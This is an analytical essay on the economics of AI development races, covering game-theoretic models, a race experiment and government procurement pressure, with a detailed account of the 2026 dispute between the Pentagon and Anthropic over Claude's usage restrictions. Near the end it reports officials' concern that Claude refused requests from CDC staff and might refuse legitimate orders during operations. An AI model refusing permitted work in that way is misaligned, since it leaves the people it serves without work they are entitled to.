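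Suppose, for example, that winning safely is worth 4 to a firm, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −10 to every firm, whoever causes it. With a few firms, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, so the winner can expect 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. With many firms, the chance rises to 30%, and the winner can expect −0.2. All the firms would then prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the others continue can expect −3, because it still shares the catastrophe and has no chance of winning, so it stays in.

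Dziuda gives the same explanation in the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy's (2026) account of the research: firms race "because other firms are racing", and a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part. This could also explain why some companies warn loudly about AI while spending billions to build it. They may sincerely believe that the race is dangerous and that quitting alone would achieve nothing. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such a firm may ask for regulation even if it is not public-spirited, since a common rule would free it from matching its rivals' cuts to safety.

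The effect of extra resources also changes at the critical number. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, extra resources can still reduce the risk of catastrophe, because firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed. When there are more firms, extra resources increase the risk. If that is right, restricting chips could make an industry with few firms less safe, and generous subsidies could do the same to an industry with many. The model doesn't give a real-world value for the critical number, so it can't be used to determine whether today's handful of frontier developers is above or below it.

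A year earlier, Polborn, one of the three, had reached the opposite conclusion about the effect of adding developers. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), developers decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make a developer's technology stronger in the contest that follows, but a catastrophe happens if the least restricted version passes an unknown threshold. A single developer is the most careful and two are the most reckless, but adding a third, fourth or fifth makes them all less reckless.

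Adding players can lead each one to relax safety less, because a small relaxation is less likely to decide the contest when there are many players. In Polborn's formula, the benefit of relaxing is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players: 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. The expected harm from relaxing falls more slowly, because a catastrophe is as bad for a player in a large field as in a small one. This result requires the prize to be fairly small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. If the prize is worth many times that loss, adding players makes matters worse.

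The models' results differ because they describe different dangers. In the 2013 model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and everyone else stops work once it exists. In Polborn's, every player ends up with a working product, and any of them can cause the catastrophe. The 2026 model adds firms' budgets, and having more firms is harmful because it changes how they spend them. In all of the models, having rivals makes a developer less careful than it would be on its own, at least when cutting corners gives enough of an advantage. They do not support a general rule that fewer rivals make a race safer.

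Polborn's model also covers players who, like many companies, differ in their attitudes to risk. In any stable outcome (strictly, any equilibrium in which players don't choose at random), they all adopt the same level of restriction, and the player who values victory most relative to catastrophe determines which levels can last. Being stricter than the rest would only lower a cautious player's chance of winning, because the least careful player already sets the risk for everyone.

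### An experiment with 338 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how real people, rather than the rational players in models, behave in a race. They recruited participants online and put them in pairs, with each person playing a company racing for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

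In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Players also earned small payments each round: 1 point each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and, if their choices differed, 2.4 for the Unsafe player and 0.6 for the Safe one.

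Only players who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in it. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

When the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, pairs had good reason to choose Safe. Two players who always did so could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 each at 60% and only 7 at 90%. In the 10% group, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points each, slightly more than if they had always chosen Safe.

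After the first round, people played Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results did not support the main ones. A maximum risk of 90% did not make people more careful than a maximum of 60%. People's taste for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played. The 10% group played Unsafe more often, but the researchers added that group after seeing how the first participants behaved.

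They then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just chosen it. An opponent's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe) by between 1.8 and 2.4, depending on what else the analysis takes into account (coefficients of 0.61 to 0.86). A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% to 70% of the time.

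This result weakened when Fernández Domingos and Han allowed each pair to have its own general tendency towards Unsafe play. The multiplier dropped to about 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect some pairs being reckless throughout, rather than one player reacting to the other. The researchers also warn against reading these associations as cause and effect, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

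The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is even weaker, though the paper's title refers to this effect. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player one step behind had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe as a player who was level (an odds ratio of about 0.74 per step of lead). That estimate was only just significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimate points the other way. The further ahead they were, the more likely they were to choose it again, which looks more like momentum than fear of falling behind.

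Players found it hard to stay safe partly because a player who always chooses Safe loses by half a step to an opponent who chooses Unsafe once and Safe from then on. The opponent takes almost no risk by doing this. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that when the risk is high, the best response is to start with Safe and then copy whatever the opponent does, as many people do in other experiments on cooperation.

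*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tests language models in the same race and also describes a version for more than two players. Frontier models adopted more extreme policies than people did, which is a reason not to substitute them for human participants in studies like this.

### How well the game fits a real race

In the experiment, a reckless player endangered only their own winnings, and losing the race was safe. At the 90% level, it was even sensible to stay slightly behind on purpose and let the other player face the lottery. The danger that worries most people about AI is different, because a company cannot protect itself from a catastrophic AI system by coming second.

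This could bias the result in either direction. People who bear all the harm from their own recklessness should be more careful than people who can pass most of it to others, so the experiment may understate how much a real race would erode safety. But players who could ruin everyone might feel responsible for the harm or find it easier to agree to stop. The private setback better matches ordinary commercial accidents, such as a rushed product that embarrasses its maker. The players were also members of the public competing for a couple of pounds, with no customers, regulators or staff to answer to.

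All of the models also treat safety as something that reduces speed or strength. Often it doesn't, since an AI system that follows instructions reliably is safer and also sells better. In the 2013 model, such a precaution would raise a team's score, so every team would adopt it without needing an agreement.

This objection narrows the claim but does not refute its central part, because customers do not reward precautions they cannot see, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. The models are therefore a poor guide to safety investment as a whole, but a better guide to precautions against rare and very large harms.

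### When the race is not a prisoner's dilemma

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If this is right, a promise to slow down is worth little without a way to enforce it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls the prisoner's dilemma reading a central tenet of the case for racing, and rejects it. It argues that racing sacrifices safety for advantage, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look, and that a player who races makes its opponents more likely to race. Together, these arguments suggest that racing may not be in a player's own interest.

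The point is clearest when a disaster would destroy the winner's gains along with everyone else's. The earlier example can show this. Winning safely is worth 4, a disaster costs everyone 10, and two developers who both race are equally likely to win. To keep the arithmetic simple, the chance of disaster is the same whether one of them builds AGI or both try. One developer can then expect:

| What the two developers do | If the chance of disaster is 20% | If the chance of disaster is 30% |
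|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Both race | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Its rival builds alone | −2 | −3 |

At 20% this is a prisoner's dilemma, because the developer gains by building whether or not its rival holds back. At 30% it still prefers to race if its rival races, but it no longer wants to build if the rival holds back, because even an uncontested victory has a negative expected value. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag if they all cooperate, but each goes after a rabbit if they doubt the others. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Both players prefer mutual restraint, but neither is assured that the other will hold back.

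In this example the change comes at a 29% chance of disaster. That threshold is lower when a disaster is worse compared with the value of winning. If a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% chance is enough. Players in the two higher-risk groups in the experiment faced a similar situation, at least if they decided once and for all to be Safe or Unsafe. If both chose Safe, neither could gain by switching, and the same was true if both chose Unsafe.

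Some studies of rivalry between countries reach a similar conclusion. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage, and finds that adding existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

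Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, replies that this holds only before the race begins. Once a developer assumes that its rival will build AGI, it faces the risk of disaster whether or not it races, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision. In the last two rows of the table, a developer whose rival races gains 1.6 by racing too if the chance of disaster is 20%, and 1.4 if it is 30%. These gains would be the same if a disaster meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 10. Tan calls the conditions in which rational players go ahead despite a negative expected value the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the disaster gets worse. Tan also predicts that smaller accidents would not slow the race.

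Tan's argument and the stag hunt are compatible, since they describe the same game under different beliefs about the rival. But the disaster cancels out of a developer's decision completely only if the developer's own conduct does not affect how likely the disaster is. In the 2013 model, a team's cuts add to the danger, so the teams keep some of their precautions. Two ignorant teams keep all of them when enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1.5. Tan also assumes that whoever comes second gets almost nothing. That assumption may fit two states seeking a decisive military lead, but it fits companies less well, since several already earn large revenues from frontier models.

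RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, also about states, takes a position in between. It argues that a state has some reason not to cheat on an agreement if it expects to suffer from a catastrophe it causes. But fear alone will not stop it from cheating to build AGI first, so its rivals also need to be able to detect cheating.

The American atomic bomb project faced a real decision of this kind during the Second World War. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, learned that an explosion might set off a reaction that would destroy all life on Earth. By his own account, the first response was that accepting Nazi rule would be better than running that risk. He later settled on a limit of about three chances in a million, the calculations came out slightly below it, and the project went on. Polborn, who retells the story, considers the precision of that figure "pure fantasy".

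Rivals may also see the same race differently. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a race between two players can become any of four games. In the first, both are content to pause, and in the second, both race. In the third, both would like to pause but neither trusts the other. In the fourth, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up, and this stops only when the laggard comes to expect a catastrophe to do more harm.

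Public statements by the heads of AI companies reveal little about whether the companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Several endorsed a joint slowdown in September 2026, as players in a stag hunt would, but players in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a rule that bound everyone. Without such a rule, a developer in a stag hunt would slow down once it had good evidence that its rivals had slowed, whereas one in a prisoner's dilemma would use the opportunity to pull ahead. Two developers may also be playing different games against each other if one puts the chance of disaster at 2% and the other at 30%. The more worried one cannot safely stop until it has persuaded the other or found a way to restrain it.

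## What changes when a government awards the prize?

In the races described so far, the winner depends on the technology. When a government awards the prize, officials decide what to reward and choose the winner. They can also change the terms later, and they have powers over the losers that ordinary customers lack.

### A buyer that sets the terms

When a developer sells to thousands of businesses, a safeguard that puts one of them off may attract another, but a developer that wants to sell AI for secret American military work has essentially one customer.

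In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He told officials to have the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". He also gave them 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend.

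The "any lawful use" rule directly targets usage restrictions. The 30-day rule threatens the military's checks more than developers' own safety testing. The 30 days start at public release, so a developer can spend extra months testing a model beforehand and still comply, but the military has to fit its checks into that period. Hegseth counted testing and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and the Air Force's Air University quotes him as saying "we are blowing up these barriers".

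Officials can also change the terms after a company has invested in meeting the old ones. Anthropic spent 18 months being vetted for a Top Secret clearance and built special versions of Claude for national security work. The military accepted limits on its use of these versions until autumn 2025, when it asked Anthropic to remove all the limits, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A clearance is worth little to other customers, so a company that has one loses more by giving up government work than a company that never applied.

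Hegseth's strategy also makes suppliers easier to replace. He ordered officials to build AI systems from parts they can swap quickly. Defense One (2026) reports that this generally pleases start-ups, which get a better chance to compete. The approach also weakens the current contractor's bargaining position.

### Tullock's contest

Economists often study competition for government favour with a model that comes from Gordon Tullock. Two companies spend effort to win a prize, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort:

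chance that company 1 wins = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts the two companies spend. If one spends 30 and the other 10, the bigger spender has a 75% chance of winning. The loser does not get its money back.

Each company gains by spending more until another dollar raises its expected winnings by only a dollar. When both spend the same amount, x, an extra dollar raises a company's chance of winning by about 1/(4x). If the prize is worth Z, that extra chance is worth Z/(4x), which equals one dollar when x is a quarter of Z. Two companies competing for a $200 prize therefore spend $50 each, and each can expect a net gain of $50. If they agreed to spend $5 each, each could expect a net gain of $95. But if one company kept to the agreement, the other could expect a net gain of about $142 by spending $27 instead.

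*Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) shows that, in the standard case, each of n companies spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize. Five companies would each spend 16% of the prize, or 80% in total. The benefit of relaxing safety in Polborn's model depends on the same fraction.

Real spending often differs from this benchmark. Lobbying usually costs far less than the favours at stake are worth, which economists call the Tullock paradox. In experiments, however, players sometimes spend more in total than the prize is worth. Dickson and colleagues can explain both findings by assuming that each extra dollar of prize matters less to people as the prize grows. People would then spend a great deal on small prizes and proportionally less on large ones.

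Rent-seeking can leave a company's models as safe as before, but it threatens safety when officials grant favours in exchange for dropped safeguards. The company then bears only part of the loss, because a missing safeguard also harms other people. In Tullock's model, a company that bears half the loss from what it gives up will give up twice as much.

### A contract for whoever drops a safeguard

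Suppose two companies compete for a contract worth 200. If both keep a safeguard, or both drop it, they split the contract. If only one drops it, that company gets the whole contract. Dropping the safeguard costs a company 60 in lost customers, unhappy staff and legal risk.

If both companies keep the safeguard, each gets 100. A company that drops it alone gets 200 − 60 = 140, and its rival gets nothing. The rival can then get 40 by dropping the safeguard too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies end up dropping the safeguard and each gets 40 instead of 100. The buyer pays 200 whatever happens, so the companies give up the safeguard for no extra money.

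Dropping the safeguard brings a company another 100 in contract revenue, whatever its rival does. The companies are therefore trapped only if dropping it costs less than 100, or half the value of the contract. The example also assumes that officials give the whole contract to the only company that drops the safeguard. When officials sign up every company that meets their terms, as they did with seven in May 2026, a company can win a place without taking its rival's.

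### Adding a threat

Now suppose that dropping the safeguard costs 150, which is more than a company can gain by dropping it, so both companies would keep the safeguard. Officials then announce that if only one company refuses to drop it, they will impose a punishment that costs that company 500. The table shows what a company gets in each case.

| What the two companies do | Dropping costs 60 | Dropping costs 150 | Dropping costs 150, and a lone refuser loses 500 |
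|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the safeguard | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| It drops, its rival keeps | 140 | 50 | 50 |
| It keeps, its rival drops | 0 | 0 | −500 |
| Both drop | 40 | −50 | −50 |

With the threat in place, there are two stable outcomes. If both companies keep the safeguard, neither gains by dropping it. If both drop it, neither will restore it alone, because its payoff would fall from −50 to −500. Both would have kept the safeguard without the threat, which has turned their situation into a stag hunt. The second outcome leaves both companies worse off than if they had never bid, and officials would not have to carry out the threat, since neither company would refuse.

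The companies can avoid this by both refusing, but each should refuse only if it is more than 90% sure that the other will too. Compared with giving in, refusing leaves a company 50 better off if its rival also refuses, but 450 worse off if its rival gives in. If the penalty were 5,000, each company would have to be more than 99% sure.

A penalty for losing makes companies spend more in Tullock's contest too. Chowdhury, an economist, generalises the contest so that the winner and loser receive different prizes. Suppose the winner gains a contract worth 200, the loser ends up 500 worse off, and neither company can avoid the penalty by staying out. Each then spends a quarter of the 700 gap between winning and losing, or 175.

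A private customer could not make a threat like this. It can stop buying from a supplier, but it cannot forbid other customers to deal with that supplier. The California judge in Anthropic's case drew a similar distinction. The judge did not question the department's freedom to choose its AI vendor, but held that the measures against Anthropic used the government's power as a sovereign rather than its power as a party to a contract.

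### Can rivals refuse together?

Michael Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, argues in the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion* that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma over government contracts. If one developer keeps its safeguards and another removes them, the second gets the contracts and an advantage later. He thinks this differs from an ordinary race to the bottom because the government maintains the dilemma through incentives, rather than it arising by accident from competition. This can work even if officials are not hostile to safety, as long as they prefer the product with fewer limits.

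Gregory attributes the companies' behaviour to neither being certain that the other will hold firm. This explanation fits the example with the threat better than it fits a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by dropping its safeguard even if it knows its rival will keep one (in the first example it gains 40 either way), so certainty would not help. If companies lack only trust, a believable promise from each to the other could be enough for both to hold firm.

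In February 2026, while Anthropic faced a deadline to accept the Pentagon's terms, Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* urged OpenAI and Google to refuse those terms together. The essay grants that taking Anthropic's place would look rational from a narrow commercial view, but calls it short-sighted. A developer that abandons its commitments when a powerful customer asks will struggle to convince anyone of its next ones. The developer also cannot check whether the military uses its model lawfully once the model is inside classified systems. If the model contributes to serious harm, the developer's reputation could suffer for years, as Facebook's did after the violence in Myanmar.

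In effect, Just Security argues that a company loses closer to 150 than 60 by dropping a safeguard. There is little evidence for this so far. OpenAI took on Pentagon work, and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was still almost three times that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Any customers it lost were too few to stop its growth, though the harms the essay describes could take much longer to appear.

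Refusing together also works only if officials are unable or unwilling to punish everyone. If they punished both companies in the example, each would get −400 by refusing, and dropping the safeguard would again be the better choice whatever the rival did. Just Security argued that developers had leverage because so few frontier models exist. But xAI had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms by then, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders note in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* that the department had also already deployed dozens of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing cooperation.

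### Money or fear?

Government contracts are now tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. At that rate, the company earns more in a day than the $200 million that its whole two-year Pentagon contract could have paid. OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), so a contract of that size would equal about a day and a half of its revenue. The two companies count revenue differently, but the difference is too small to change the conclusion.

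Anthropic was much smaller when it made its decision. The growth rates in The Straits Times imply revenue of a little under $5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Even then, the contract would have brought in only about 0.5% of that revenue.

A defence contract can be worth more than its price because, as Gregory notes, the work can give a company data it could not get elsewhere and lead to further contracts, some worth billions. A young developer with few customers would also find $100 million a year much harder to turn down.

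Exclusion threatened Anthropic with far larger losses. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the company could lose hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Department of Defense work alone. If other customers interpreted the government's actions broadly, the total could reach "multiple billions", according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. Even $2 billion would be 20 times what the contract could pay in a year. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries.

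Rao was asking a court for help and had reason to stress the danger. In early March, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected, because it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. Anthropic's revenue then grew by more than 140% in the second quarter. But the judge had blocked the government's measures in late March, so this growth does not show what full exclusion would have cost.

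Anthropic agreed in negotiations to remove most of its restrictions on military use, but kept the last two when Hegseth threatened to exclude it. The sums at stake suggest that fear of exclusion should be much the stronger pressure, yet the company conceded more in ordinary bargaining than under the threat, perhaps because the easy concessions came first.

The threat may have influenced other companies more than the one it targeted. Trade associations for government contractors told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Such fear is hard to measure because no dispute arises when a company quietly drops a safeguard to avoid trouble.

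### Rewarding tests instead

The same competition can raise safety if officials reward something else. Suppose a company wins the whole contract, worth 200, if it alone runs an extra set of safety tests, and the companies split the contract if both or neither run them. The tests cost 60.

If neither company tests, each gets 100. A company that tests alone gets 140 and its rival gets nothing, so both test, and each gets 40. These are the payoffs from the first example with the choices reversed. The companies are no better off than in that example, but competition now produces two better-tested models.

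The US government already rewards some kinds of care. To sell cloud services for sensitive government work, a company needs a security authorisation under the FedRAMP programme, and Anthropic's models received one at a high level in June 2025. Cloud providers and the military also test each new Claude model before the military uses it, and Anthropic does not supervise those tests. The military is therefore better placed than most customers to tell a well-tested model from one backed only by its developer's assurances.

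A buyer mostly rewards the kinds of safety it needs. The military wants secure models that follow orders, and has less reason to pay for tests of whether a consumer chatbot would help a novice make a biological weapon. Gregory sees a broader shift in the meaning of "safety", from protecting the public from AI systems to ensuring that the state can control them.

Because the contracts are small, they can do only limited good or harm. In the example, a company will pay for extra tests only if they cost less than half the contract's value, so a $200 million contract could buy at most $100 million of additional testing from each of two competitors. Officials would have more influence if they made testing a condition of access to all federal work.

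### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

In these examples, a dropped safeguard counts as a loss to the company, whether or not the public loses too. Supporters of the Pentagon's position think that suppliers should not impose such limits. When Hegseth cut Anthropic off, he wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes the same case, pointing out that nobody elected Amodei and that the arms maker Lockheed does not get to "dictate targeting doctrine". It adds that federal law already prohibits mass surveillance of US citizens and that the department's policy restricts autonomous weapons.

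This argument has force because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody votes on a company's terms of service. People who admire Anthropic's two restrictions might not admire a company that refused to let its AI help defend an ally the company disliked.

But a company that refuses to sell on certain terms has no veto if the military can buy elsewhere, as Hegseth said it could. Manufacturers also routinely warn customers about what their products cannot safely do, and Anthropic told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. On surveillance, the company argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing law. If so, a use might be lawful only because Congress had never considered it.

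The case for democratic control also concerns how the military uses a finished model. It gives officials no particular reason to want less testing before release, and elected officials could just as legitimately demand more.

Schneier and Sanders accept that the Pentagon can reasonably insist on products that meet its needs, and object only to its threats against a company that declines. They argue that if the public finds a military use of AI unacceptable, the remedy is a new law. A legal ban would also prevent companies from winning contracts by offering to allow that use.

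## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented case of officials punishing an AI developer for refusing to drop a safeguard. Anthropic kept two usage restrictions that the Pentagon wanted removed, the government stopped doing business with the company, and competitors took over its work. Whether this was a race to the bottom, as it appears to be, depends on what the competitors agreed to.

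The effect on other developers also depends on what officials were punishing. If it was Anthropic's restrictions, any developer with similar limits has a reason to drop them, but if it was Anthropic's public criticism, a developer could keep its limits and stay quiet. Two federal courts have disagreed about which it was.

### The contracts of July 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Biddle later obtained more than 400 pages of the contract documents, many heavily redacted. In them, all four companies agreed to build prototypes for work ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

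The companies also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and to brief it on their latest and upcoming models. In return, the military could give them test data and information about its missions and the threats it faced. Sharing this much makes it harder for a buyer and a supplier to end their relationship.

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's rules for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials worked under those two prohibitions for about two years without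 calling them a security risk.

### From negotiation to ban

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its general AI portal, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. From December to March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, exchanged emails and draft contract wording. Amodei raised Claude's unreliability in lethal autonomous warfare and the risk that, in surveillance, it would collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

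In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either disputed use of AI: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who should set the limits. Officials would not let a supplier add restrictions beyond those in law, and Anthropic thought the law did not forbid enough.

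On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and the military's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to serve national defence, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act implies that national defence needs it.

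Amodei refused publicly on February 26, the same week Anthropic revised its safety policy. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

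Hegseth signed the formal findings on March 3. The next morning, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. The military also kept using Claude. Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used it in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets.

### The companies that stepped in

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on the day of the ban. Altman called the deal "definitely rushed". On May 1 the Pentagon announced a list of companies whose AI it would use on classified networks. Early reports named seven, and Oracle was the eighth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Google was on the list, although hundreds of its employees had urged its chief executive that week to refuse classified work.

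A document that OpenAI and the government signed on February 6 indicates that they were already expanding their contract almost three weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum, although the timing of OpenAI's agreement makes it look as if the company took advantage of Anthropic's misfortune. Hegseth's January strategy covered every AI contract, so OpenAI would probably have faced the same demand even if Anthropic had never objected. The ban did make OpenAI's agreement more valuable, because the Pentagon suddenly needed a replacement for Claude.

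### Which uses do the agreements prohibit?

OpenAI claims one more limit than Anthropic demanded. Its spokesman told Biddle that the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If that is right, the Pentagon accepted roughly the same limits from OpenAI that it had punished Anthropic for demanding.

The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that legal experts doubt OpenAI's commitments mean much without explicit exceptions in the contract. Amodei argued that the government could carry out mass surveillance within existing law by using commercial data sets about Americans. A clause against *unlawful* surveillance would allow this, so ruling it out would take a clause against mass surveillance of any kind. Parnell could sincerely say that mass surveillance is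 illegal and still leave open the practice that worried Amodei.

Google's agreement appears more permissive than OpenAI's. In 2025 Google dropped its ban on using its AI for surveillance and weapons, and its classified agreement is for "lawful operational use". OpenAI had publicly listed its three limits, while Google did not respond to the Los Angeles Times. The papers Biddle obtained contain an oversight section for OpenAI but none for Google or xAI. This is weak evidence, because he was still waiting for those two companies' classified agreements.

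Some of the other companies negotiated limits too. A source told the Los Angeles Times that Nvidia's agreement requires the military to use its models consistently with civil liberties and constitutional rights. Michael said guardrails were negotiable with all the companies, provided they were consistent with the government's values and restrictions. "All lawful uses" may therefore have been less rigid in practice than it sounds.

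Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in her office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about its contractual guardrails.

Officials have also described Anthropic's terms in conflicting ways. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as saying in November that the company prohibited using its software for weapons development. But *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from RedState, a conservative site that presents the appeals ruling as a significant win for the administration, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had permitted.

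### Who controls how the model behaves?

A developer can limit a model's use by contract or by training the model to refuse certain requests. Once Anthropic had delivered a Claude model to the military, it could not change the model, switch it off or see what soldiers typed. The military's version had a monitoring system that scored how risky each request looked, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the system could not block anything. Anthropic could influence Claude's behaviour only by training it before delivery.

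The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version of its model with "minimal refusal rates", according to a contract document described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI says that the document was an early draft, that it rejected the language, and that the signed contract does not include it.

The evidence conflicts on whether the document was the signed contract. Biddle had requested only final contracts, and the document was not marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI. The document is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not of what OpenAI accepted.

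OpenAI also agreed to send engineers into the military, including combat commands, to help staff use its models. These engineers could give the company some of the knowledge of military use that Anthropic lacked. They could also help remove refusals that obstructed officials. The section on "System Oversight" might show which is more likely, but the government redacted all of it.

### What happens in a disagreement?

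Michael told the California court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. This was the basis for his charge that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military operations. The company was apparently offering a way to get exceptions to a prohibition, though no commander would want to phone a supplier in the middle of an attack. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage restrictions.

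Anthropic also could not have enforced a refusal during an operation. If it thought the military had broken the terms, it could only complain or decline to supply the next model. Under "all lawful uses" terms, a supplier has no basis for complaint unless it believes officials have broken the law, and the government's own lawyers will usually judge that first.

### The government's reasons

The best argument for excluding Claude is that it might be unreliable. A military unit that depends on an AI model needs to know that the model will work when lives are at stake, and a model trained to refuse certain tasks might mistake a legitimate order for one of them. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this argument in the appeals court's majority opinion. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC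 Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Officials pointed to two incidents. In one, Claude refused requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. RedState reports that Anthropic gave the court news articles identifying the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

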